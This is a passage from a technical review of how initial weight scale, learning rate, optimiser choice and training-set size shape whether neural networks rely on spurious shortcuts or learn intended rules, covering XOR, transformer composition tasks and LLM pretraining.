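Rich training also generalised better in experiments on XOR without a shortcut. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) trained networks on two angles, each given as a sine and a cosine. Each angle counted as "on" in one half of the circle, and the label was the XOR of the two. They varied the variance of the initial weights and left a square region of angle pairs out of the training data. Networks with small initial weights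 gave the right answers in the missing region, but networks with large initial weights didn't. The small-weight (rich) networks had learned to ignore the sines or cosines that carried no information about the label, while the large-weight (lazy) networks still mixed all the inputs at random.

These were tanh networks, so larger initial weights also made their starting functions more complex. This could explain some of the failure, and scaling the output instead of the weights would separate the two effects. But ReLU networks show a similar gap. *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (2021) reports that a network with only four hidden ReLU units came close to the lowest possible error on noisy XOR data when all its weights were trained. With the first layer frozen at random values, which approximates lazy training, networks did much worse unless the noise was low.

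Lazy networks can learn such targets if they are large enough. In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) studied quadratic targets, which include products like XOR, using units that square their input. With fewer units than inputs, fully trained networks could do far better than lazy ones. With more units than inputs, both reached zero error. This result assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't remove lazy networks' need for many more examples.

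Leaving the rich regime may therefore reduce both a network's reliance on a shortcut and its ability to learn the target. The lazy network in Morwani and colleagues' proof gave some weight to the non-linear inputs, but each of those inputs was informative by itself. XOR requires the network to find a useful pair of inputs, which lazy training struggles to do.

None of these studies tests the trade-off directly. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations used only small values of θ, from 0.0001 to 0.01. Repeating them with much larger values, and measuring accuracy separately on ordinary examples and exceptions, would show whether a lazier network learns XOR or only becomes less certain about the shortcut.

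## Rules or memorised answers: initial scale in transformers

In the XOR problem, small initial weights led networks to the shortcut, which was simpler than the intended rule. In other tasks, the intended solution is simpler. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions by Reasoning or Memorizing* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers on a task that they could solve either by learning four arithmetic operations or by memorising a much larger set of answers. With small initial weights, the transformers learned the operations.

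### Four operations and sixteen pairs

Each input is a list of nine tokens. Two neighbouring tokens, called anchors, stand for operations, and the number just before them is the key. The other six numbers don't affect the answer.

| Anchor | Operation |
|---|---|
| 1 | add 5 |
| 2 | add 1 |
| 3 | subtract 2 |
| 4 | subtract 8 |

The network has to apply both operations to the key. In the list 52, 33, 36, 2, 4, 78, 92, 24, 58, the key is 36 and the anchors are 2 and 4, so the answer is 36 + 1 − 8 = 29. Keys run from 20 to 99, so the network can't confuse them with anchors.

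Four anchors make 16 ordered pairs. The researchers labelled 14 of them correctly. They gave the pair (3, 4) a false label, the key minus 6 instead of the key minus 10, and left (4, 3) out of the training data. The key 60 shows what this tests:

| Input | Result of applying the operations | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 3, 4 | 50 | 54 |
| 60, 4, 3 | 50 | none |

A network that answers 50 to the second input has learned what anchors 3 and 4 do separately, while one that answers 54 has treated the pair as equivalent to its reverse.

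Both answers extend a real pattern in the data. The operations only add and subtract, so the order of the anchors doesn't matter in any correctly labelled pair. The researchers accept that (4, 3) has no natural correct answer. In an extended study, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed the ambiguity by leaving out both orders, so the model could no longer copy from the reversed pair.

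### The exponent γ

Both studies draw each initial weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation

1 / d_in^γ

where d_in is the number of inputs to the layer. A larger γ means smaller weights. The table converts γ to the weight scale s for layers with equal numbers of inputs and outputs.

| γ | Standard deviation, width 400 | s, width 400 | s, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
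| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The usual default is γ = 0.5. Because γ is an exponent, any other value gives an initial scale that differs from the default by a larger factor in wider networks.

### From operations to individual answers

The 2024 study trained transformers with two to six layers and a width of 400, with γ from 0.3 to 0.7. Networks with small initial weights tended to give the answer that follows from the operations. Those with larger initial weights tended to give the answer copied from the reversed pair, and at some settings they did so nearly 100% of the time. With the largest weights, deeper networks scored below 90% even on pairs they had trained on. GPT-2 showed a similar shift from one answer to the other.

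The study reports these results mainly as heat maps. For each of the two possible answers, the researchers took the best accuracy from nine learning rates and averaged it over three random seeds. The two accuracies at one setting can therefore come from different networks, which makes the boundary between the solutions less certain.

The 2025 study found three kinds of solution in GPT-2, illustrated by γ = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The table pairs each one with the researchers' account of what the networks learn.

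| Initial weights | What the network learns | Trained pairs, new inputs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | four operations, which it composes | good | good |
| medium | ten mappings, one for each pair regardless of order | good | poor |
| large | answers to individual examples | poor | poor |

There are ten mappings because four pairs repeat an anchor and the other twelve share six mappings, one for each pair and its reverse. The boundary isn't entirely sharp, because at the large end of the medium range, networks stopped treating a pair and its reverse alike but still handled new inputs for trained pairs.

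The networks' internal signals support this account. In a two-layer network with γ = 0.8, the first layer copied the key to each anchor's position, and the second layer combined the two results. With γ = 0.5, the first layer merged the two anchors before the network brought in the key. Only the γ = 0.8 network used nearly parallel vectors to represent different inputs with the same answer, such as 36 followed by 3, 3 and 30 followed by 2, 2, which both give 32.

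### Weights that align before they spread out

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to how the weights grow. When the initial weights are small, the weight vectors of many neurons turn towards a few shared directions early in training, which is called condensation. Neurons that point the same way compute nearly the same thing, so a wide layer acts like a narrow one. Training adds directions only as fitting the data requires them, and four operations require fewer directions than ten mappings do. Large initial weights already point in many directions, so the network can fit individual examples with small changes.

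*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) distinguishes this alignment from a related effect in a one-layer transformer with very small initial weights. In condensation, a weight matrix turns towards one direction. In rank collapse, it comes to depend on only a few directions, which needn't merge into one.

The transformer studies measure complexity through the weights, often by the stable rank of a matrix:

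stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the matrix's singular values, largest first, which give its strength along different directions. Four equal values give a stable rank of 4, while 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.03. Stable rank isn't interchangeable with Fourier or Lempel–Ziv complexity, because it describes the weights and they describe the function the weights compute.

In the 2025 study, the stable rank of the first layer's query matrix, which helps set where attention goes, fell as the solutions moved from memorised answers to learned operations. In networks that learned the operations, the number embeddings also became orderly, with numbers 3 or 4 apart lined up in two directions. The gaps between the four operations are all sums of 3s and 4s.

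If networks with small weights add complexity only when necessary, pairs that break the rule should slow their training. The researchers tested this by giving false labels to more and more mirrored pairs and measuring training time. With γ = 0.8, training took longer as the number of exceptions grew, while with γ = 0.5 it took about the same time. When only (1, 2) and (2, 1) broke the rule, the γ = 0.8 networks were also slow to learn (1, 1) and (2, 2), which followed the rule but shared the same anchors.

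### Why some tokens separate early

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, traced the effect to the first steps of training. They trained a two-layer transformer on a mix of two kinds of anchor. Anchors 11 to 20 added their own value to the key, while pairs of anchors from 1 to 10 had a randomly chosen answer for each key. With γ = 0.3, the model learned both kinds at almost the same rate and made no progress on held-out sums. With γ = 0.8, it learned the sums much faster than the random answers and also improved on held-out sums.

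When all the weights are tiny, the network gives nearly the same prediction for every input. In the researchers' simplified model, the embedding of a token t then changes at the rate

r_t · (P_t − 1/V) · M

where r_t is how often the token appears, P_t is the distribution of correct answers in inputs that contain it, V is the number of possible tokens and M is a product of other weights. M is the same for every token, so two tokens separate early only if their answers are distributed differently or they appear at different rates.

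The additive anchors have different distributions of answers. Keys run from 21 to 120 and average 70.5, and the other anchor averages 15.5, so the average answer is 97 for inputs containing anchor 11 and 106 for those containing anchor 20. The random-answer anchors all have the same distribution of answers, so their embeddings stay alike and the network does not distinguish them well.

This early advantage doesn't require a rule. When the researchers drew random answers from a range that depended on the key and anchors, the network learned them faster than ordinary random answers. Even a short rule can lack the advantage, as in modular sums whose keys cover every remainder equally, because every anchor then has the same spread of answers.

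### When smaller weights made rules harder to learn

This may help explain a result in the opposite direction from *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026). Ali replaced the four arithmetic operations with eight random shuffles of 16 keys. The network had to apply two shuffles in turn and was tested on pairs it hadn't seen. Ali's γ multiplies the usual weight size, so it corresponds to the weight scale s.

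| s | Runs with over 50% accuracy on held-out pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 of 12 | 64% |
| 1.1 | 12 of 12 | 97% |

These values of s correspond to exponents of about 0.67 and 0.48 in Ali's networks of width 64, which are within the range of the 2024 study. But every shuffle produces all 16 answers equally often, so the early signal that Yao and colleagues describe is missing. The order of the shuffles usually matters too, so networks can't rely on mirrored pairs.

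Ali's own explanation is that composed rules depend on products of weights from different layers. In a simplified model, these rules develop at a rate proportional to s², while the rate of memorisation doesn't depend on s. Small weights can then leave too little time to learn the rule. However, memorisation is independent of s here because the model stores memorised answers in a separate table for each pair.

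Without weight decay, accuracy on held-out pairs in this task stayed between 13% and 17% at every scale tested, so scale alone wasn't sufficient. Stronger alignment also wasn't always better. When Ali varied weight decay at s = 0.8, networks with an intermediate number of effective directions performed best, and those with the fewest failed.

### Pretraining language models

In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested small initial weights on ordinary text, mathematics and code. They trained models with 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens, using γ = 0.5 or γ = 1. Smaller weights reduced the cross-entropy loss on held-out text at every size, but the gain shrank from about 0.05 for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest.

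The researchers traced the shrinking gain to two common settings. One is a small constant ε in the normalisation layers, which divide a signal x by

√(mean of x² + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero and is usually 10⁻⁵. In a model of width 2,048 with γ = 1, the mean of x² starts at about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is much smaller than ε, so the normalised signal is only about 15% of its intended size. With γ = 0.5, it is about 99%.

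The other is standard attention, which tends to put much of its attention weight on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Smaller initial weights made this worse. Gated attention, which multiplies each attention head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1, reduced the problem. The table shows how much each change lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Change | Reduction at γ = 0.5 | Reduction at γ = 1 |
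|---|---|---|
| lowering ε to 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| adding gated attention | 0.004 | 0.047 |

With both changes, the advantage of γ = 1 grows from 0.003 to about 0.08. Hang and colleagues estimate that this equals the gain from making the model 79% larger. They found the same pattern in two mixture-of-experts models with about 1.5 and 3 billion total parameters, which use only some of those parameters for each token.

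The next table gives benchmark accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with both changes.

| Type of task | Benchmark | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | ARC-C | 27.3 | 29.0 | 1.7 |
| Knowledge | TriviaQA | 8.8 | 13.0 | 4.2 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 25.3 | 27.1 | 1.8 |
| Commonsense and general reasoning | HellaSwag | 38.7 | 43.4 | 4.6 |
| Commonsense and general reasoning | BBH | 28.2 | 29.5 | 1.3 |
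| Commonsense and general reasoning | SocialIQA | 40.2 | 40.2 | 0.1 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 2.7 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

The paper describes the gains as largest on tasks that demand reasoning. This is true of mathematics, where the average gain was 4.5 points, but the other reasoning tasks gained only 2.0 points on average, less than the 2.6 for knowledge tasks. Scores on TriviaQA, which mainly tests recall of facts, improved more than those on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Smaller weights seem to have made the model better in general, with an extra benefit in mathematics.

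An analysis of individual tokens gives some support to the reasoning account. Most predictions changed little or became slightly worse, while a minority improved a lot. The gains were largest for fairly difficult tokens, which often depended on earlier context, and smaller for the hardest ones, which were typically noise or rare symbols.

The weights also aligned and then spread out, as in the small transformers. With γ = 1, the stable rank of the first layer's matrices fell steeply and then rose, while with γ = 0.5 it declined slowly. Both models started with a high stable rank because random weights point in many directions whatever their size. By this measure, small weights therefore start out complex, and training simplifies them before adding complexity again.

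### How small is too small

Very small weights leave a transformer unable to do much with its input at first. Because of the residual connections, the signal passes through almost unchanged if the updates that the layers add to it are negligible. Hang and colleagues estimated the size of the updates for a model of width d:

- The embedded input has a length of about d^(1/2−γ).
- Normalisation changes that length to about d^(1/2).
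- Each of the two weight matrices in a layer then multiplies it by about d^(1/2−γ), so the update has a length of about d^(3/2−2γ).

Dividing the update by the input gives

d^(1−γ)

For a width of 2,048, this ratio is about 45 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 1 and 0.2 at γ = 1.2. In training, the loss fell as γ increased from 0.5 to 1 and rose above that. The researchers therefore recommend γ = 1 as the default.

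An earlier study, *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), found larger gains but changed weight decay as well as the initial scale. It trained models with 0.9 and 2.4 billion parameters on 600 billion and 1 trillion tokens. Smaller initial weights and ten times more weight decay together raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 19.4 and 11.0 points. The larger model lost 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. That model used γ = 0.58 because smaller initial weights tended to cause sudden jumps in the loss, so the best scale in theory isn't always practical.

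### The desirable scale depends on the task

Small initial scale favours the simpler solution in both the anchor task, where this helps, and the main shortcut experiments, where it hurts.

| Task | Scale changed | Simpler solution | Effect of a smaller scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | prefactor p | read the shade | more reliance on the shortcut |
| Faces and birds | output scale α | probably gender or background | more reliance on the shortcut early in training |
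| Anchor pairs | initial weights, through γ | compose four operations | more use of the intended rule |

The theory of how networks learn XOR when a linear shortcut is also available fits the same pattern. The tasks use different scales and measures of complexity, so the table compares only the direction of the effects. Ali's results show that the pattern has exceptions.

Even in the anchor task, whether a small initial scale helps depends on what people want. If the label for (3, 4) were correct and order didn't matter, the right answer to 60, 4, 3 would be 54, and the same behaviour that gave the network with small weights the right answer before would now give it the wrong one.

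An image experiment in the 2025 study comes closer to testing for shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues trained an image generator on four of the eight combinations of two colours, two shapes and two sizes. Across those four, shape was correlated with the other attributes. When asked for a small red circle, which was not among them, the generator drew a triangle if its initial weights were at the default scale and a circle if they were smaller. The smaller scale made the generator rely less on a spurious correlation, probably because treating each attribute separately was also the simpler solution. The evidence consists of sample images, without error rates.

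The pretraining results don't measure how much the models rely on shortcuts. A model can score higher on a reasoning benchmark because it follows the intended steps more often, or because it makes better use of cues that happen to predict the answers. Telling these apart requires questions where the cue would lead to the wrong answer, and Hang and colleagues don't report such a test.

The analysis by Yao and colleagues gives a reason for caution about small initial weights. If most film reviews in the training data that mention a particular director are negative, the director's name has a distinctive distribution of labels, so small initial weights should help the network pick out that name early, just as they help it pick out an anchor that adds 11.

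## Learning rate, optimiser and amount of data as rival explanations

Like initial scale, the learning rate, the optimiser and the number of training examples affect whether a network learns a shortcut. Some studies changed one of these while keeping the scale fixed, and the networks shifted between relying on spurious and core features. If an experiment varies one of them along with the scale, researchers can mistake its effect for an effect of scale.

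### Larger training steps

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Each image in their Double MNIST dataset shows two handwritten digits side by side. The left digit always gives the label. The right digit is brighter and matches the label in all but 2.5% of the 60,000 training images. In the test images the two digits are unrelated, so a network that uses only the right digit gets about 10% accuracy.

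The experiments used ReLU networks trained with SGD at a constant learning rate until they classified every training image correctly. The rate was raised from one run to the next until training broke down. Test accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. The table shows the lowest and highest values for each network.

| Network | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
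| Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Convolutional | 0.005 to 0.4 | 84.0% | 94.6% |
| ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| ResNet50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 43.1% | 96.1% |

The learning rate made the most difference in the largest networks. Every network fitted the training data, so unfinished training can't explain the difference. In a separate test on coloured digits, training for longer barely changed accuracy at either low or high learning rates.

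The effect also appeared on other tasks, though its size varied. On ten-class collages of digits and photographs, a ResNet18's accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 47.5%, while a fully connected network's stayed between 35.2% and 35.4%. On CelebA, a pretrained transformer's worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. The paper describes hair colour as the spurious feature in CelebA and gender as the core one, the reverse of the usual task, so this result may not be comparable with others.

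Higher learning rates also improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which contain no deliberately added shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues used attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer, and found that networks trained at higher rates relied less on the background. They take this as strong evidence that ordinary datasets contain hidden shortcuts. The maps are indirect evidence, though, and don't show that relying less on the background caused the gain in accuracy.

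### Why confident mistakes matter

The proposed explanation is that networks tend to learn the shortcut first, whatever the learning rate. A high learning rate then makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in its answers, including its wrong answers on the exceptions, the training images where the shortcut fails. With cross-entropy, as in the XOR analysis, these mistakes contribute far more to the loss than the correct answers do.

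Suppose the network follows the shortcut with a margin of m on every image. The error is then ln(1 + e^(−m)) on an ordinary image and ln(1 + e^m) on an exception. If 2.5% of the images are exceptions, their share of the total error grows quickly with m:

| Margin m | Error on an ordinary image | Error on an exception | Exceptions' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 10% |
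| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 95% |

At a high learning rate, a few exceptions can therefore dominate training and push the network away from the shortcut. At a low rate, the network has more opportunity to memorise them while keeping the shortcut. Across datasets, test accuracy correlated strongly with the exceptions' peak share of the error during training. This supports the explanation, but the researchers didn't vary that share independently of the learning rate.

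Most of the benefit of a high learning rate seems to come early in training. On CIFAR-10, starting at a rate of 0.1 and lowering it to 0.001 by step 1,000 worked almost as well as keeping it at 0.1 throughout. Initialisation scale also acts most directly at the start of training, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the learning rate.

Other settings can have as much influence as the learning rate. For a ResNet18 on Double MNIST, changing only the batch size (the number of examples per step) moved accuracy between 85.4% and 96.6%. Changing only the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, moved it between 85.6% and 95.7%. Changing the penalty on large weights moved it between 86.8% and 97.1%.

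These results only partly settle whether step size explains the coloured-digit curves, where a larger prefactor also meant larger steps. The fully connected network, the closest match to the networks in that experiment, gained only about three points on Double MNIST over a 500-fold range of learning rates, which suggests that step size plays a modest role. But the coloured-digit networks minimised squared error, which penalises confident mistakes differently, and their tanh and sine units are more sensitive to absolute step size than ReLUs.

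### Adam and gradient descent

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared Adam with gradient descent on a task with two informative inputs. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster.

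For a two-layer ReLU network, they proved that gradient descent turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, which produces a straight decision boundary. They also analysed sign descent, which is Adam without its running averages, and found that it turns half of the units towards the horizontal axis and the rest towards the two diagonals, so the boundary bends.

The difference comes from how each method treats a weak signal. If the gradient for a unit's two weights is (0.9, 0.1), gradient descent changes the first weight nine times as much as the second. Sign descent uses only the signs, so it changes both equally. The proof for sign descent requires small initial weights, and both proofs assume unlimited data and a simplified error measure. In simulations without these simplifications, the bent boundary improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

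The differences were sometimes much larger when the data contained a shortcut. In one task, zeros had a red patch in the corner and ones and twos had a green one, and the test images had these colours swapped. The table also includes two-class collages in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time, and four standard benchmarks. The task in MultiNLI is to classify how two sentences relate, and the spurious feature is negation words. The task in CivilComments is to classify whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is mentions of demographic groups.

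| Task | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch | accuracy with colours swapped | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| Collages | worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Waterbirds | worst-group accuracy | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | worst-group accuracy | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | worst-group accuracy | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | worst-group accuracy | 43.7% | 69.6% |

Networks trained with Adam still relied on the shortcut in the collages. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Adam's advantage over SGD was smaller than the variation between runs. The gaps were larger on text, but on CivilComments SGD's average accuracy was also 10.7 points lower, so SGD may simply have trained the language model less well. For each of the two photograph benchmarks, the researchers used one SGD setting from earlier work but tried several settings for Adam. Since the learning rate alone can change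 how much a network relies on a shortcut, uneven tuning could account for some of the differences.

In another experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues varied both the optimiser and the scale of the initial weights. Each input had 50 bits. Eight of them determined the label through a complex rule, and one spurious bit agreed with the label 90% of the time. They multiplied a common default for ReLU weights by 1, 0.1 or 0.01. After training, they refitted the last layer to measure how well the network's features captured the complex rule and the spurious bit, with 1 as a perfect score.

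| Initial weights | Core rule, SGD | Core rule, Adam | Spurious bit, SGD | Spurious bit, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × default | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 × default | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 × default | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

With SGD, making the initial weights ten times smaller raised the core score from 0.51 to 0.79, but with Adam it had no effect. A researcher could therefore conclude that initial scale matters or that it doesn't, depending on the optimiser. The SGD result also contrasts with the coloured digits, where a smaller prefactor favoured the shortcut. However, at the smallest scale, SGD's features also captured the spurious bit most accurately.

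### Muon and the strength of the shortcut

Adam's advantage over SGD can also reverse. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser used to train language models such as DeepSeek-V4. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of patterns with different strengths, called singular values. Muon sets all these strengths to about 1 before each update, so a weak pattern changes the weights about as much as a strong one.

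The researchers analysed a two-layer linear network with small initial weights and a simplified version of Muon. The table compares two components of the target with strengths of 4 and 1. The times are relative and can be compared only within a column.

| Component's strength | Time to learn it, gradient descent | Time to learn it, simplified Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gradient descent learns the strong component first, much as in the rich regime of the two-mode model of faces and birds. With Muon, both components grow at the same rate, so the weak one, which needs to grow less, finishes first.

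To test this on images, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST digit, at a different position for each class. Both the digit and the pixel predicted every training label. The network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and its initial weights always had a standard deviation of 0.01. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each optimiser, then tested the network on digits without the pixel and on digits with another class's pixel.

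At the default pixel intensity of 1, the SGD network relied on the digit for longer than the Muon network and reached a higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel. At the end of training, when digit and pixel disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Adam also did worse than SGD. As the researchers made the pixel more intense, Muon overtook SGD. The paper plots this reversal but doesn't give the accuracies.

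The strength of the shortcut determines which optimiser does better because gradient descent learns strong features first. Doubling the pixel's intensity doubles its correlation with the label but leaves the digit's unchanged. When the pixel is faint, gradient descent learns the digit first, which leaves little error that using the pixel could reduce. Muon learns both at once, so it also learns the faint shortcut. When the pixel is intense, gradient descent learns it first, while Muon is more likely to learn the digit because it still learns both together.

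This can reconcile the two papers. In one of Vasudeva and colleagues' set-ups, the centres of the two classes are 0.6 apart horizontally, while the paired clusters lie only 0.3 above and below the axis. The simple feature is therefore also the stronger one, and gradient descent should do worse in that case. A faint pixel is simple but weak, and gradient descent favours the digit over it. This shows that "simplicity bias" can refer to an order set by strength, even when the weaker feature follows the simpler rule.

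The digit-and-pixel comparison has limits. The researchers compared the best digit-only accuracy at any point in training, and finding that point requires images without the shortcut. They also gave Muon a weight decay of 0.1 and mention none for SGD. But the switch doesn't require the pixel to predict every label, since it also appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. That test used images where the digit and pixel disagreed.

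Muon may also make initial scale matter less. In a simplified attention model, the paper shows that gradient descent needs a time proportional to 1/(λ²ε) to learn a component, where λ measures how strongly the inputs vary in that direction and ε is the initial weight size, so halving the initial weights doubles the time. With simplified Muon, the time doesn't depend on ε. This resembles the 50-bit experiment, where initial scale mattered with SGD but hardly at all with Adam.

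Gradient descent's preference for strong features can also help a transformer find a shared rule, but the evidence is fragile. Researchers trained small transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. Models trained with SGD could then count in steps of −2, which was not in the training data, but models trained with Muon or Adam couldn't. SGD's advantage disappeared when they switched to cross-entropy, added layer normalisation or included the usual two-layer networks after attention.

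### How much data a complex rule needs

The number of training examples can also determine which feature a network learns. Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression. To transmit a dataset's labels to someone who already has the inputs, a sender can first describe a rule and then correct its errors. The total cost in bits is

cost = L + N·e

where L is the length of the rule's description, N is the number of examples and e is the average cost of correcting the errors, per example.

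Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and leaves 0.3 bits of error per example, which is about the error of a yes-or-no rule that is right 95% of the time. A complex rule takes 200 bits to describe but leaves only 0.1 bits of error per example, which corresponds to being right nearly 99% of the time.

| Examples | Shortcut | Complex rule | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 bits | 210 bits | shortcut |
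| 900 | 290 bits | 290 bits | equal |
| 5,000 | 1,520 bits | 700 bits | complex rule |

The complex rule takes 180 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per example, so it gives the shorter total description above 180/0.2 = 900 examples. A more accurate shortcut raises this threshold. If the shortcut left only 0.2 bits of error per example, the complex rule would save 0.1 bits per example and need more than 1,800 examples.

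For real networks, the researchers estimate L by training the same architecture on increasingly large datasets in which only one feature is informative. They add up the extra error on new examples before the network has fully learned the feature. A rule is simple in this sense if the network learns it from few examples, which is different from having low Fourier or Lempel–Ziv complexity.

A test of the theory used images of handwritten digits, and the network had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit always indicated the right answer and its colour indicated the right answer 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on the digit when it was large.

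In another version, the digit matched the label only 85% of the time. Colour was useless by itself, but a pattern of pixels at the edge of the image determined which colour went with which label. Colour and pattern together predicted the label perfectly, but this cue was hard to learn because each of the two ways of pairing colours with labels had 50 patterns. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate training-set sizes and switched to the colour and edge pattern when they had more data. More data can therefore make a network less reliable under changed conditions if a complex spurious cue predicts the training labels better than the core feature does.

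The researchers varied the reliability and complexity of the features and compared the training set size at which the theory predicted each switch with the size at which trained networks switched. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The networks changed over gradually rather than at a sharp threshold, probably because they can use parts of both features. The theory considers only rules based on separate features, and predicting a switch requires knowing those features and training extra networks on each.

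Architecture, optimiser, learning rate and initialisation scheme stayed the same throughout, but networks with more data probably trained for far more steps. With 64 images per step, one pass through the data takes 2 steps for 100 images and about 1,560 for 100,000. The researchers stopped training when three passes brought too little improvement, so networks with more data had more steps to learn the complex feature.

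Initial scale could also affect the switch by making a rule easier or harder to learn. Suppose that with smaller weights, learning the complex rule took 110 bits instead of 200, and nothing else changed. The network would then switch to the complex rule at 450 examples instead of 900. An experiment with 600 examples would show that scale determines which feature the network learns, while one with 300 or 2,000 examples would show no effect.

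### What a scale experiment has to control

To attribute a change in feature use to initial scale, an experiment must hold the other influences fixed or vary them jointly with scale.

| Influence | Control |
|---|---|
| Step size | test several learning rates at every initial scale |
| Optimiser | keep the optimiser, momentum, batch size and weight decay the same, then repeat with another optimiser |
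| Training length | compare networks after equal numbers of steps and at equal training error |
| Sample size | repeat with several training set sizes, keeping the share of exceptions the same |
| Feature strength | keep the brightness or size of each feature the same, then repeat with a stronger and a weaker shortcut |

The absolute size of a training step and its size relative to the weights can both matter, as with the coloured digits. No single learning rate keeps both the same when the initial weights change, so the experiment needs to test each initialisation scale at several learning rates.

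A grid of three initial scales, three learning rates, two optimisers and three training set sizes has 54 settings, or 270 runs with five random seeds each. This is practical for the small networks in the coloured-digit experiment. If smaller initial weights increase reliance on the shortcut in every part of the grid, then learning rate, optimiser and amount of data can't be the whole explanation. If the effect appears only with one optimiser or training set size, as the 50-bit experiment and the compression example suggest it might, the conclusion should cover only those conditions.

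Choosing the best learning rate separately for each initialisation scale doesn't solve the problem, because the choice would depend on whether the validation images contain the shortcut. Reporting results at every learning rate avoids having to make that choice.
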